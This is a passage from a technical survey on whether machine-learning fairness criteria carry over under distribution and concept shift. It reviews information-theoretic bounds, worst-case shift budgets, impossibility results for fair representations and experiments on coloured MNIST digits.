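
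√JS ≤ √( I(Y;T|Z=z) / 2α ) + √( KL / 2 ).

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, between the true test distribution of the label and the model's prediction. KL is the model's training error at z. The square root of JS obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from the test distribution to the model is at most the distance from test to training plus the distance from training to model. The two terms on the right of the bound limit these last two distances. The paper uses the overall α, but the bound at a single z requires the smaller domain's share of cases with that value. With the overall α, the bound can fail at a value that is common in training and rare in the test domain.

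If both terms are zero, the model predicts correctly from Z in the test domain, and the only remaining error is the lost information. No guarantee holds for values of Z that never occur in training.

A developer therefore wants features that predict the label well and have little latent concept shift. Discarding information at random does not achieve this. Suppose the first part of X has a stable relation to the label and the second part is related to selection. Dropping the second part removes the concept shift, but dropping the first can increase it. The developer cannot compute I(Y;T|Z) during training, because every training case has T=1, but can record a variable E that influenced the selection and penalize dependence on E instead.

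### The criteria as penalties

E can be an environment, such as a hospital or a year, or a protected attribute, such as sex. Training minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty weighted by λ. Each fairness criterion corresponds to one penalty.

| Criterion | Penalty | Guarantee | Condition on selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | I(Z;E) | None | |
| Sufficiency | I(Y;E\|Z) | I(Y;T\|Z) ≤ I(Y;E\|Z) | T depends only on E and noise |
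| Separation | I(E;Z\|Y) | I(Y;T\|Z) ≤ I(Y;T) + I(E;Z\|Y) | T depends only on E, Y and noise |

These penalties apply to the features Z, not to the final decision. If Z satisfies independence or separation, so does any decision computed from Z. If Z satisfies sufficiency, so does the score P(Y=1|Z), but a yes-or-no decision based on that score can violate it, because people above the threshold in one group may have higher scores than those above it in another.

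**Independence.** Equalizing the distribution of Z across environments does not equalize the label's distribution given Z, so independence does not bound concept shift. It can even create concept shift where there was none. Suppose a model's only input is a blood marker that is present in everyone with a disease and in nobody else. The disease affects 20% of one group and 80% of another, and the first group makes up 90% of the training domain and 10% of the test domain. Concept shift is zero because the marker determines the label in both domains. But any feature that depends on the marker will be distributed differently in the two groups, so Z must ignore the marker to satisfy independence. The model can then only predict the average prevalence, which is 26% in the training domain and 74% in the test domain. If the domains are equally large, this difference amounts to a latent concept shift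 of 0.17 bits.

**Sufficiency.** The label cannot reveal less about E and T together than about T alone, so

I(Y;T|Z) ≤ I(Y;E,T|Z) = I(Y;E|Z) + I(Y;T|Z,E).

If selection depends only on E and noise, T carries no further information about Y once E is known, so the last term is zero and the guarantee remains.

When E is the sensitive attribute, this condition on selection describes a change in group sizes. Sufficiency then protects against the kind of concept shift seen among the loan applicants with identical files whose repayment rates differed by group. A representation satisfies sufficiency if it contains whatever explains that difference. Including the group itself would be enough. But if the model is not allowed to use the group and no other input explains the difference, a representation that satisfies sufficiency may not exist.

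**Separation.** Here the steps are

I(Y;T|Z) ≤ I(Y,Z;T) = I(Y;T) + I(Z;T|Y),

I(Z;T|Y) ≤ I(Z;E|Y).

The second line holds because, among cases with the same label, selection depends on the features only through E. When E is the sensitive attribute A, the condition on selection allows group sizes and the prevalence within each group to change while P(X | Y,A) stays fixed. A fixed classifier keeps its true and false positive rates under these shifts.

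The extra term I(Y;T) measures the change in overall prevalence, and enforcing separation does not reduce it. A developer who knows the test prevalence can correct for this change with Bayes' rule, by multiplying the predicted odds by the ratio of the test odds of a positive label to the training odds. The overall prevalence is enough, because under separation Z has the same distribution in every group among people with the same label. The bound can also be loose. In the blood-marker example, the marker itself satisfies separation and has no latent concept shift, but the bound is 0.17 bits.

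A constant representation always satisfies separation, but for some data no other representation does. Which penalty works therefore depends on how the data were generated, as Federici and colleagues' experiments on colored digits confirm.

### The assumption behind the guarantees

Both guarantees are theorems of probability and do not require a causal graph. However, the quantities on their right-hand sides are defined over the whole population, including the test domain, while a developer can compute the penalties only on training data. Federici and colleagues therefore assume that a criterion that holds among cases with T=1 also holds in general. Showing that enforcing a criterion reduces concept shift thus requires assuming that the criterion itself carries over to the test domain.

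The assumption can fail badly. Suppose three hospitals treat the same number of patients, and half of the patients at each are sick. Hospitals 1 and 2 supply the training data. Both use a portable scanner, which leaves a mark on the image, for 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. Hospital 3, the test domain, keeps its portable scanner for routine checks and uses it for 10% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones. Let Z be the mark and E the hospital.

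Within the training data, the mark is equally common in both hospitals, equally common among the sick, and equally predictive of illness. All three penalties are therefore zero, and no value of λ would make the model stop using the mark. The model's accuracy is 90% in training and 10% at Hospital 3, and the latent concept shift is 0.48 bits. This does not contradict the sufficiency theorem, because I(Y;E|Z) is also 0.48 bits in the whole population, even though it is zero in the training data.

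The selection conditions show when the assumption is safe. If selection depends only on E and noise, each hospital's patients have the same distribution inside and outside the training data. Sufficiency in training then extends to the population, provided that every hospital in the test domain also contributed training cases. For separation, every combination of hospital and label in the test domain must also occur in training. The guarantees are therefore well supported when the test domain is a new mix of known environments, but applying them to an entirely new environment requires extrapolation.

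A few training cases from the new environment would help little in practice. If 1% of the training data came from Hospital 3, the sufficiency penalty would rise from zero to only about 0.02 bits. A developer would need enough data to distinguish 0.02 bits from sampling error, and a large λ to make the model abandon a feature that predicts correctly nine times out of ten in the other 99% of the data.

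### When the label causes the inputs

Assumptions about causes can also justify the extrapolation. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. If the arrows describe a stable process, such as a disease changing the appearance of a lung, they limit what can differ in an unobserved domain.

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, study the case in which the label Y and the sensitive attribute A both cause the inputs X. For example, pneumonia and sex both affect a chest X-ray. Y and A may also be associated in the data without either causing the other, perhaps because of how a hospital recruits patients. P(A | Y) can change between domains, while P(Y) and P(X | Y, A) stay fixed.

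The researchers call a model risk-invariant if its average loss is the same in all such domains. They prove that separation in the training domain implies risk invariance. Let R(a,y) be the average loss among people in group a with label y. The overall loss is

Σ_y P(Y=y) · Σ_a P(A=a | Y=y) · R(a,y).

The inner average depends on the mix of groups unless the predicted scores satisfy separation, in which case R(a,y) is the same in every group. Suppose a model detects 90% of pneumonia cases in women and 60% in men. It detects 87% of all cases if women make up 90% of the pneumonia patients, but only 63% if they make up 10%.

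This proof assumes only that P(Y) and P(X | Y,A) do not change, and the causal graph is a reason to believe that. The converse result depends more heavily on the graph. Makar and D'Amour assume that the label affects the inputs only through some features X\*, that the attribute does not influence X\*, and that a model can recover X\* from X. They also require the training data to contain every combination of label and group. The best risk-invariant predictor is then P(Y=1 | X\*), which satisfies separation because X\* is independent of the attribute among people with the same label.

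When base rates differ, an informative model cannot satisfy both separation and independence, so the same predictor violates independence. Enforcing independence would therefore make the model worse across domains. Enforcing separation also lowers performance in the training domain, where a patient's sex is a useful clue, but not below the best performance that stays constant across domains.

Makar and D'Amour tested this on 21,232 chest X-ray studies from a public dataset. They removed many healthy women from the training data, so that women made up 90% of the pneumonia cases and 10% of the healthy ones. An ordinary neural network performed best on test data with the same association between sex and pneumonia, and deteriorated quickly as the association weakened or reversed. Adding a penalty for violating independence produced a model that relied on sex in the opposite direction. That model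 had a smaller independence gap than the best method but was less robust.

The best method reweighted the training cases so that sex and pneumonia became unrelated, then enforced independence on the reweighted data instead of enforcing separation directly. With the proportions above, a healthy woman gets a weight of 3.4 and a woman with pneumonia a weight of 0.38. The direct separation penalty did worse because it is estimated separately for sick and healthy patients in each small batch of images, which makes it noisy. Features that seemed to satisfy separation on the training images satisfied it less well on new images from the same distribution, so separation can fail to carry over from the training sample to the population even without any shift.

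The shifts were created by resampling, so P(X | Y,A) stayed fixed by design. The assumptions are less plausible in other problems. The paper gives the example of heart conditions, which look very different in the electrocardiograms of children and adults, so a model could not separate the signs of disease from the signs of age.

### Other causal structures

If the inputs cause the label, the conclusion can reverse. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines counterfactual invariance as the requirement that, in each individual case, changing the attribute A and whatever parts of the input it influences should not change the prediction. When A is a protected attribute, this is equivalent to counterfactual fairness. Developers cannot check the requirement directly, because nobody observes the same person with a different attribute. But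 it implies a statistical criterion that they can check, and the causal graph determines which one.

| How the data arise | Criterion implied by counterfactual invariance |
|---|---|
| The label causes the inputs | Separation |
| The inputs cause the label, and A and Y share an unobserved cause | Independence |
| The inputs cause the label, and the sample was selected by A and Y | Separation, if the link between A and Y is purely spurious |

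"Purely spurious" means that, once A is known, the part of the input that A does not influence contains all the input's information about the label.

One of their examples is a model that predicts from a review's text whether readers will vote it helpful. The attribute is the review's sentiment, which should not matter. Suppose book buyers write more cheerful reviews than other shoppers and also vote reviews helpful more often. A score based only on writing quality can then satisfy independence, because it has the same distribution among cheerful and gloomy reviews, but it violates separation. A gloomy review is less likely to be about a book, so if it received many helpful votes, it was probably well written. Gloomy reviews therefore score higher than cheerful ones with the same number of votes.

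Suppose instead that votes and sentiment have no common cause, but whoever assembled the dataset kept mostly positive reviews with many votes and negative reviews with few votes. Quality and sentiment become associated in the sample, but only through the votes. The association disappears among reviews with the same number of votes, so the score satisfies separation but violates independence.

Veitch and colleagues also prove that the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest training loss remains the best such predictor in certain test domains. These domains must have the same causal graph and the same P(Y) as the training domain, and can differ only in the shared cause or the selection. When the label causes the inputs, the result needs no further condition. When the inputs cause the label, the link between A and Y must be purely spurious, and a shared cause must add to the effect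 of the inputs without interacting with it. The theorem does not guarantee that the predictor's loss will stay the same across domains.

The theorem shows that counterfactual invariance implies the criterion, but a model can satisfy the criterion without being invariant, for instance if an unmeasured factor influences both the attribute and the inputs. The researchers therefore tested the penalties on Amazon reviews. In one task, a language model predicted whether a review was about clothing, a label that causes the text. In the other, it predicted the review's helpfulness, which the text causes. In both tasks, sentiment was associated with the label in training, and the association reversed in some test sets.

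Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply as the association changed, and on helpfulness it dropped below chance. The penalty that matched the causal structure gave the best accuracy across domains but somewhat reduced accuracy in the training domain. The wrong penalty could do harm, as on the clothing task, where enforcing independence made predictions more sensitive to swapping positive adjectives for negative ones.

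Choosing a criterion requires knowledge that the training data do not contain. The argument for separation is strongest in diagnosis, where a disease produces the inputs. In lending, income and debt plausibly influence repayment, so the argument depends on whether group and repayment are associated because of a shared cause or because of how the lender selected its records.

### Recent attempts at a single framework

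More recent papers link fairness and distribution shift in general terms. *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (Mehta, 2025) proposes I(Ŷ;A|Y) as one measure for several problems. It measures unfairness if A is a protected attribute, reliance on a shortcut if A is a spurious feature, and sensitivity to shift if A is the domain. The definition is sound, and the measure is zero exactly when separation holds.

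The paper's main theorem is false. It states that if a model has nearly the same value of this measure on two datasets with overlapping features, its accuracy in the worst-off group must also be nearly the same. The proof treats Fano's inequality, which gives a lower bound on the error rate, as an upper bound. Case 2 is a counterexample. The measure is zero before and after the shift and the features overlap by 80%, but accuracy falls from 80% to 60% in every group. Mehta reports that predictions matched observed differences in accuracy to within one percentage point for six pairs of datasets, but the counterexample still disproves the theorem.

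*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares definitions instead of proving bounds. The survey considers shifts in which only some features keep a stable relation to the label. If the environment is treated as the protected attribute, learning only the stable features amounts to sufficiency. Requiring those features to have the same distribution in every environment adds independence. The survey pairs separation with generalized label shift, in which some features keep the same distribution among cases with the same label. It also connects a change in group sizes with unequal average losses, since a model trained mostly on one group tends to fit that group best.

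These correspondences let researchers borrow training methods from one field for the other, but they do not prove that fairness transfers to a new domain. They also depend heavily on treating the environment as the protected attribute. Suppose that at every hospital, a model detects 90% of cases in men and 60% in women, and half the patients with the disease are women. It then detects 75% of cases at each hospital. If the hospital is the environment E, the true positive rates are equal across environments, but the gap between men and women is still 30 percentage points.

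## Worst-case bounds and impossibility results

A developer with no data from the test domain cannot calculate the fairness gap there, but may be able to calculate how large it could be. This requires a limit on how far the test domain can differ from the training domain. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) presents a general framework for calculating this worst case.

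### Shift budgets

The framework starts with a disparity function, which assigns a number to a fixed classifier on any distribution and equals zero when the classifier meets the fairness criterion. For independence, the function sums the differences in acceptance rates between all pairs of groups, so with two groups it equals the fairness gap. For separation, it sums the differences in true positive rates (TPR) and false positive rates (FPR).

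A shift measure D_a compares the joint distribution of inputs and labels in group a across the two domains, and a budget b_a limits it. Each group has its own budget, so a bank can allow for large changes among young applicants and small ones among older applicants. The worst case is the largest disparity that any test distribution within the budgets can reach:

v(b) = sup { test disparity : D_a ≤ b_a for every group a }.

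If all budgets are zero, v is the training disparity. Otherwise infinitely many distributions may fit within the budgets, so nobody can find v by trying them all. Suppose, however, that one more unit of group a's budget never raises the worst case by more than L_a. Then

test disparity ≤ training disparity + Σ_a L_a·b_a.

This is a Lipschitz bound, where L_a is the sensitivity to shifts in group a. If the effect of a shift diminishes as the shift grows, knowing the sensitivity at the training distribution is enough.

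### Bounds for changes in prevalence and inputs

Under a group-wise prevalence shift, separation carries over exactly, so only independence needs a bound. Let b_a be the largest possible change in group a's prevalence. For two groups,

test gap ≤ training gap + Σ_a b_a·|TPR_a − FPR_a|.

In Case 3 of the one-input example, group B's prevalence fell from 0.5 to 0.2, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2. A budget of 0.3 for group B alone gives a bound of 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18, equal to the gap that appeared. If both groups have a budget of 0.3, the bound doubles to 0.36. The gap reaches 0.36 if the two prevalences move by 0.3 in opposite directions, but stays at zero if both fall by 0.3. Chen and colleagues point out that the bound does not depend on the direction of the shift and is larger for more accurate classifiers.

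The bound for changes in the inputs uses the ratio ω_a(x) = P_test(x | a) / P_train(x | a), which shows how much more common an input has become in group a. Let r_a be the group's acceptance rate in training. For two groups,

test independence gap ≤ training gap + Σ_a √( r_a(1 − r_a) · Var(ω_a) ),

where the variance is over the training inputs. The reason is that the change in a group's acceptance rate equals the covariance of ω_a and the decision, and a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. Every test input must also be possible in training, since the ratio is otherwise undefined.

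Suppose the share of group B with X=1 falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Then ω is 0.4 for people with X=1 and 1.6 for people with X=0, so its variance is 0.36. The bound is √(0.25 × 0.36) = 0.3, again equal to the actual gap. The bound becomes loose when inputs that the classifier ignores also change. If nine more binary inputs, all independent, shift in the same way, the variance rises to about 20.6 and the bound to 2.3, although no gap in acceptance rates can exceed 1. A developer can avoid this by calculating the ratio for the model's score instead of all its inputs.

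Chen and colleagues present this result under covariate shift, but their derivation does not use the label, so the bound also holds under concept shift.

True positive rates (TPRs) depend on the label, so the paper assumes that P(Y | X,A) stays fixed and looks for the lowest and highest TPR each group can reach within its budget. The worst gap is the largest possible difference between two groups' TPRs. In the one-input example, if the share of people with X=1 can range from 0.2 to 0.8, each group's TPR can range from 0.50 to 0.94, and the gap can reach 0.44.

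The paper makes an error when it applies its general bound to applicants who improve their scores to be accepted. Scores start evenly spread between 0 and 1, and people up to a distance m below the threshold τ try to cross it, with less success the further away they start. The printed formula limits each group's contribution to the gap to (2/3)·τ(1 − τ)·m. But if τ is 0.5 in both groups and m is 0.3 in one group and zero in the other, the first group's acceptance rate rises from 0.50 to 0.65, an increase of 0.15, while the formula's limit is 0.05. The formula omits the square root in the general bound, and restoring it raises the limit to 0.22.

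### The census check

Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on about 1.6 million records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Their classifiers used ten features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They applied classifiers trained on a state's 2014 data to the same state in 2018, and classifiers trained in one state to other states in the same year. A statistical test suggested that the label had shifted more than the inputs over time, and that the reverse was true between states. The researchers therefore used the prevalence bound for the comparison over time and the covariate-shift bounds for the comparison between states.

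Between 2014 and 2018, the prevalence bound overestimated the change in the independence gap but had the right order of magnitude. Between states, the bound for independence was useful only for some thresholds. The bound for true positive rates was above the gap, as an upper bound should be, and was tightest for accurate classifiers.

The comparison over time is a weak test of the prevalence bound. When wages rise and the threshold stays at $50,000, more people count as high earners even if their jobs, hours and education are the same. This concept shift raises the prevalence and so loosens the bound, but it does not change a fixed classifier's acceptance rates. It may have caused some of the overestimate.

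### When the label's relation to the inputs can change freely

The bounds derived for prevalence and true positive rates each hold one conditional distribution fixed, either P(X | Y,A) or P(Y | X,A). The general definition of v(b) fixes neither. It covers any concept shift within the budget because D_a compares inputs and labels jointly, but Chen and colleagues give no formula for that case.

A simple one follows if D_a is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A group's TPR is P(Ŷ=1, Y=1 | a) divided by its prevalence π_a. In the worst case, a shift of size b_a turns that much probability from accepted positive cases into rejected positive cases, or the reverse, so

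|change in TPR_a| ≤ b_a / π_a.

The FPR can change by at most b_a / (1 − π_a). In Case 1, the label probabilities in group B moved from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, a total variation distance of 0.2. Group B's TPR could fall by at most 0.4 under the bound, and it fell by 0.2.

Separation is fragile when a label is rare. Suppose 5% of a group has a disease and a classifier detects 80% of the cases. If doctors widen the diagnosis to include another 1% of the group, all of whom the classifier rejects, the classifier's TPR drops to 67%, even though the old and new distributions differ by only 0.01 in total variation.

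The main difficulty is choosing the budget, because unlabeled test cases place no limit on a change in P(Y | X).

Splitting a compound shift into a covariate shift and a prevalence shift does not help either, because, as Chen and colleagues note, adding their two bounds requires information about the distribution after the first shift but before the second. In the example where the share of group B with X=1 falls to 0.2, the difference between TPR and FPR shrinks from 0.60 to 0.44. The effect of a later change in prevalence would depend on this new difference, which the developer has not observed.

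### Several training domains and one unseen domain

Learning from several training domains in order to predict in a domain that supplied no data is called domain generalization. Pham, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Fairness and Accuracy under Domain Generalization*, bound the separation gap in the unseen domain. Here the gap is the difference in TPR plus the difference in FPR, for two groups, so it cannot exceed 2. For a model that predicts from learned features Z, the bound is

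test gap ≤ average training gap + √2 · d_X + √2 · d_Z.

- d_X is the distance between the test domain and the nearest training domain, measured on the inputs.
- d_Z is the largest distance between any two training domains, measured on the features.

Both distances compare people with the same label and group. For each of the four combinations of label and group, the researchers take the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two domains, then add up the results. The bound does not include prevalence, so it allows P(Y | X) to change. *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains* (2019) has an earlier result that similarly adds divergences between domains to the training gap in equalized odds.

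If the unchanged example is the only training domain and Case 1 is the test domain, the training gap and d_Z are zero. In group B, the share of people with X=1 falls from 0.8 to 0.6 among positive cases and rises from 0.2 to 0.4 among negative ones. Each change corresponds to a distance of about 0.19, so the bound is √2 × 0.37 ≈ 0.53, compared with an actual gap of 0.40.

For fairness to transfer, the training gap and both distances must be small. Training can reduce the training gap and d_Z, but d_X depends on the unseen domain and the raw inputs, so no choice of features changes it. In the earlier example, the two training hospitals used a portable scanner mostly for sick patients. If the third hospital reverses this practice for men only, a model that relies on the scanner's mark still has a training gap and d_Z of zero, but its TPR and FPR at the third hospital each differ by 0.8 between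 men and women. The term √2 · d_X is at least 2.06, so the bound is consistent with this failure but too large to rule out any gap.

Pham and colleagues also give conditions for perfect transfer. The test domain must be a mixture of the training domains, and P(Z | Y,A) must be the same in all of them. The separation gap is then the same in the training and test domains. The same restriction to new mixes of known environments limited the penalties on representations.

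### Why no representation is fair everywhere

Some researchers have tried to build fairness into the data itself. A data owner would release only the features Z, and any classifier trained on them would be fair, no matter who trained it. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) gives a guarantee of this kind. An adversary predicts group membership from the features and the label, and its best possible score bounds the equalized-odds gap of any classifier that uses those features. The guarantee applies to the distribution on which the adversary is scored.

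Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation can guarantee fairness under every distribution. Their result for independence assumes that the population consists of two non-empty groups, that the representation is not constant (so some classifier that uses it accepts some people and rejects others), and that the test distribution can be any distribution over the same population.

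The proof constructs a bad distribution for any such classifier. Because the classifier does not treat everyone alike, it must accept someone in one group and reject someone in the other. If half of the test cases match the accepted person and half match the rejected one, the groups' acceptance rates are 100% and 0%, the largest gap possible. The proof does not use labels, so it holds even if the correct label for every input stays the same.

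Shifts in the inputs can break separation in a similar way, unless the classifier is always right or always wrong. But Lechner and colleagues' main theorem keeps the input distribution fixed and changes the labelling rule, which is pure concept shift. It considers two rules, f and g, that disagree for some people. At least one rule gives the two groups different base rates. The theorem states that no representation can then do all of the following:

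- allow a perfectly accurate classifier for f and another for g;
- guarantee separation for every classifier when f supplies the true labels;
- guarantee separation for every classifier when g supplies them.

If the representation allows perfect prediction of both rules, then a user could choose either f or g as the classifier. Guaranteed separation therefore requires g to have equal error rates across groups when f is the truth, and f to have equal error rates across groups when g is the truth. Each group consists of people who are positive under both rules, only f, only g, or neither. By the first requirement, the ratios of "only f" to "both" and of "only g" to "neither" must be the same in the two groups. By the second, so must the ratio of "only f" to "neither". All four shares must then be the same in both groups, which makes the base rates equal and contradicts the premise.

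Suppose each group has 100 people, f marks those who are qualified for an engineering job, and g marks those who are qualified for a sales job.

| | Both jobs | Engineering only | Sales only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Group 2 | 18 | 12 | 14 | 56 |

An employer who hires engineers by their sales qualification has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, so separation holds. Separation fails for an employer who hires salespeople by their engineering qualification, because the TPR is 75% in group 1 and 56% in group 2, and the FPR is 33% in group 1 and 18% in group 2.

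The theorem needs one more exception than the paper states. If g is the opposite of f, as with "will repay" and "will default", a representation that contains only f meets all the requirements, whatever the base rates. The paper proves the case in which all four sets contain people and states that the other cases are analogous, but this one is not. The exception is trivial in practice, since the answer to either rule determines the answer to the other.

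Lechner and colleagues conclude that, even without a shift, a representation can guarantee sufficiency for every classifier only if the groups' base rates are equal. This is because a user can always accept everyone, which makes each group's positive predictive value equal to its base rate.

These results are strong because they cover every classifier, including one that a malicious user chooses. An employer who wants to hire good salespeople, however, would use the perfect classifier for g, which satisfies separation because it makes no errors. The main theorem also requires perfect accuracy on both tasks, and it does not give the minimum gap when predictions are only fairly accurate.

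### Fairness over a limited family of shifts

These proofs rely on extreme distributions, such as a bank receiving applications only from the strongest candidates in one group and the weakest in the other, which no bank does. In practice, a classifier needs to stay fair only under plausible shifts, and the impossibility results do not rule out useful bounds for those.

In the one-input example, if everyone in one group has X=1 and everyone in the other has X=0, the ratio ω has a variance of 1 in each group. Chen and colleagues' bound is then 1, which matches the gap in Lechner and colleagues' proof. If the shares with X=1 are 0.6 and 0.4, the variance is 0.04 and the bound falls to 0.2. Lechner and colleagues suggest studying how what a representation can guarantee depends on the similarity between tasks.

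This reply is convincing for shifts in the inputs, because developers can often use unlabeled data to check whether a shift belongs to the family they planned for. The stability guarantee of Taturyan and colleagues, for example, covers every mix of groups but no change in the data within a group. In *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020) train a classifier against an adversary that picks the worst test labels consistent with statistics from the training data. Their method needs unlabeled test cases and assumes that P(Y | X,A) is fixed. If P(Y | X,A) changes, the method may equalize true positive rates for the wrong labels.

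Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, study what a representation can guarantee for unknown tasks when fairness only has to be approximate. They describe a representation by two numbers. The first, α, is the total variation distance between the two groups' features. The second, β, is 1 minus the distance between the features of positive and negative cases, so it is small when the features predict the label well. They prove that seven measures of unfairness, covering all three criteria, are at most a constant times the larger of α and β. When base rates differ, α and β cannot both be zero. In the job example, features that identify every qualified engineer must have an α of at least 0.2, the difference between the groups' base rates.

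Shen and colleagues assume the input distribution stays the same but let the user choose any label. A pure concept shift changes only the label, so their guarantee covers it if the features still predict the new label well. Checking that condition requires labels from the test domain.

More recent work uses distances that take account of how similar two cases are. One is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The Hellinger distance, on which *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) bases its certificates, does not depend on similarity. It reaches its maximum of 1 whenever two distributions have no cases in common, even if their cases are nearly identical. *The Double-Edged Sword of Knowledge Transfer* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance to bound unfairness between groups of users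 when a recommender system transfers knowledge between domains. The bound grows with the distance between the groups in the training domain and with the shift between domains. It applies to outcomes computed from the model's output, so it does not cover error rates that depend on a changing label.

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, come closer to a certificate for concept shift. They calculate the worst fairness gap over all distributions within Wasserstein distance δ of the data. The number of people with each combination of group and label stays fixed, but their inputs can change, so P(Y | X) can too.

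In the simplest version, each person's inputs can move by at most δ. The TPR gap can then grow by the share of one group's positive cases that the classifier narrowly rejects plus the share of the other group's that it narrowly accepts, where "narrowly" means within δ of the decision boundary. If these shares are 5% and 4%, the gap can grow by 9 percentage points. A version that limits the average movement instead covers Case 1, because group B's label probabilities changed there while its base rate stayed at 0.5. If the groups are equally large and moving between X=0 and X=1 counts as a distance of 1, the average movement in Case 1 is 0.1. With that limit, the worst possible TPR gap is 0.4, twice the gap in Case 1.

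In an experiment on home equity credit applications, Ehyaei and colleagues drew 1,000 records, trained a classifier and calculated the worst-case gap for δ = 0.01, then repeated this 10,000 times. The worst-case gap usually exceeded the gap in the full dataset. This supports using the method to protect against sampling error, but the experiment did not include a new domain. The certificate also does not cover any concept shift that changes a group's base rate, such as a revised diagnosis that makes a disease more common in one group.

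## Controlled experiments on coloured digits, simulated loans and images

In a controlled experiment, researchers create the shift themselves, so they know which part of the distribution changed and by how much. Some experiments test whether enforcing a fairness criterion reduces concept shift, and others test whether a criterion met in the training domain still holds in the test domain.

### Three versions of the colored digits

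Federici and colleagues tested their theory on Colored MNIST (CMNIST), a set of handwritten digits printed in red or green. The task is to predict a binary label Y, which is 1 with a probability of 75% for digits from 5 to 9 and 25% for digits from 0 to 4. A model that uses only the digit is therefore right three times out of four.

Color also predicts the label, but the relationship depends on the environment E. Among images with Y=0, 90% are red in environment 0, 80% in environment 1 and 10% in environment 2. Among images with Y=1, the red shares are 10%, 20% and 90%. Environments 0 and 1 form the training domain, and environment 2 is the test domain. In training, color predicts the label better than the digit does, so a flexible model relies on color whenever the two disagree. Its accuracy is 85% in training and 10% in the test domain.

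The researchers added one dependence to make each of two variants:

- In d-CMNIST, the environment affects the digit. Low digits (0 to 4) make up 60%, 20% and 50% of the three environments. The label depends on the digit as before, so P(Y | digit) is the same everywhere.
- In y-CMNIST, the environment affects the label. Y=0 makes up 60%, 20% and 50% of the three environments. Each label keeps its own mix of digits, so P(digit | Y) is the same everywhere.

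In both variants, environment 0 supplies three quarters of the training data, which keeps digits and labels evenly balanced overall.

Mutual information is usually hard to compute for images, but here the handwriting style is unrelated to the label and the environment, so only the colour and the digit matter. These have 20 combinations, so every information quantity is a short sum. The concept shift I(Y;T|X), converted to bits, is 0.32 in CMNIST and 0.34 in each variant. It is zero for a representation that contains only the digit, and 0.41 bits in CMNIST and 0.44 in the variants for one that contains only the colour.

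The next table gives the penalties each criterion assigns to the two features in the training data, based on the probabilities and information values in the appendix by Federici and colleagues. The appendix gives the independence penalty for color in d-CMNIST as a tenth of its correct value, so the table uses the value calculated from the appendix's probabilities.

| Penalty in bits (color / digit) | CMNIST | d-CMNIST | y-CMNIST |
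|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, I(Z;E) | 0 / 0 | 0.009 / 0.091 | 0.037 / 0.022 |
| Sufficiency, I(Y;E\|Z) | 0.014 / 0 | 0.024 / 0 | 0.064 / 0.069 |
| Separation, I(E;Z\|Y) | 0.014 / 0 | 0.011 / 0.069 | 0.010 / 0 |

A strong fairness penalty makes the model rely on the digit if predicting from the digit incurs no penalty and predicting from the colour does. Sufficiency and separation both meet this condition in CMNIST, but only sufficiency meets it in d-CMNIST and only separation in y-CMNIST. Independence never meets it. In CMNIST, colour satisfies independence as well as the digit does, and in d-CMNIST the penalty for the digit is ten times larger than the penalty for colour.

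Here E is an environment, not a demographic group, so the experiment doesn't measure how a model treats men and women, for example.

### Results for the exact criteria

Federici and colleagues measured performance by cross-entropy, where lower is better. Cross-entropy equals a model's error, as they define it, plus the uncertainty that would remain even with perfect predictions. In CMNIST, the published probabilities imply that a model using the whole picture has a cross-entropy of 0.51 bits in training and 1.99 bits in the test domain. A model using only the digit has 0.81 bits in both domains, and a model that ignores the picture and always predicts 50% has 1 bit.

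To test the criteria without the complications of a neural network, the researchers optimized a table that assigns each of the 20 combinations to one of 64 values of Z, with some randomness allowed. They repeated this for penalty weights λ from zero to a million.

The results matched the pattern in the penalties. In CMNIST, both sufficiency and separation reduced the test cross-entropy while keeping useful information. In d-CMNIST, only sufficiency did so, while separation and independence did no better than a penalty on the total information in Z, which does not depend on the environment. In y-CMNIST, only separation removed the latent test error without discarding all the information in the image. Sufficiency failed there because no representation satisfies it when the environment affects the label directly. Independence did not help in any version.

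The penalty needs a large weight, λ, because the training data contain only weak evidence against color, which matches the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. In CMNIST, dropping the color raises the training cross-entropy by 0.30 bits but lowers the sufficiency penalty by only 0.012 bits. A model that uses only the digit has a lower total loss than one that uses the whole picture only if λ exceeds about 24.

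### Trained approximations of the criteria

Nobody can compute these penalties exactly for ordinary images, so developers use approximations. Federici and colleagues compared four that use the environment:

- A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) stands in for independence. A second network tries to guess the environment from Z, and the encoder learns to prevent this.
- A conditional version (CDANN) stands in for separation. It also gives the second network the true label.
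- Invariant risk minimization (IRM) stands in for sufficiency. It looks for features from which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment.
- Variance-based risk extrapolation (VREx) penalizes differences in the average loss between environments. Its design draws on both sufficiency and independence.

All four used the same architecture. The researchers trained each network for 25,000 steps, steadily raising the penalty from a small initial value, and repeated every run with three random seeds. A convolutional network, a type designed for images, gave similar results.

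In CMNIST, most methods gave results close to those of the criterion they approximate. The failures appeared in the variants, where the choice of criterion matters most. IRM ended far from the best solution in d-CMNIST, although enforcing sufficiency exactly works there, and CDANN performed poorly in y-CMNIST, where enforcing separation exactly works.

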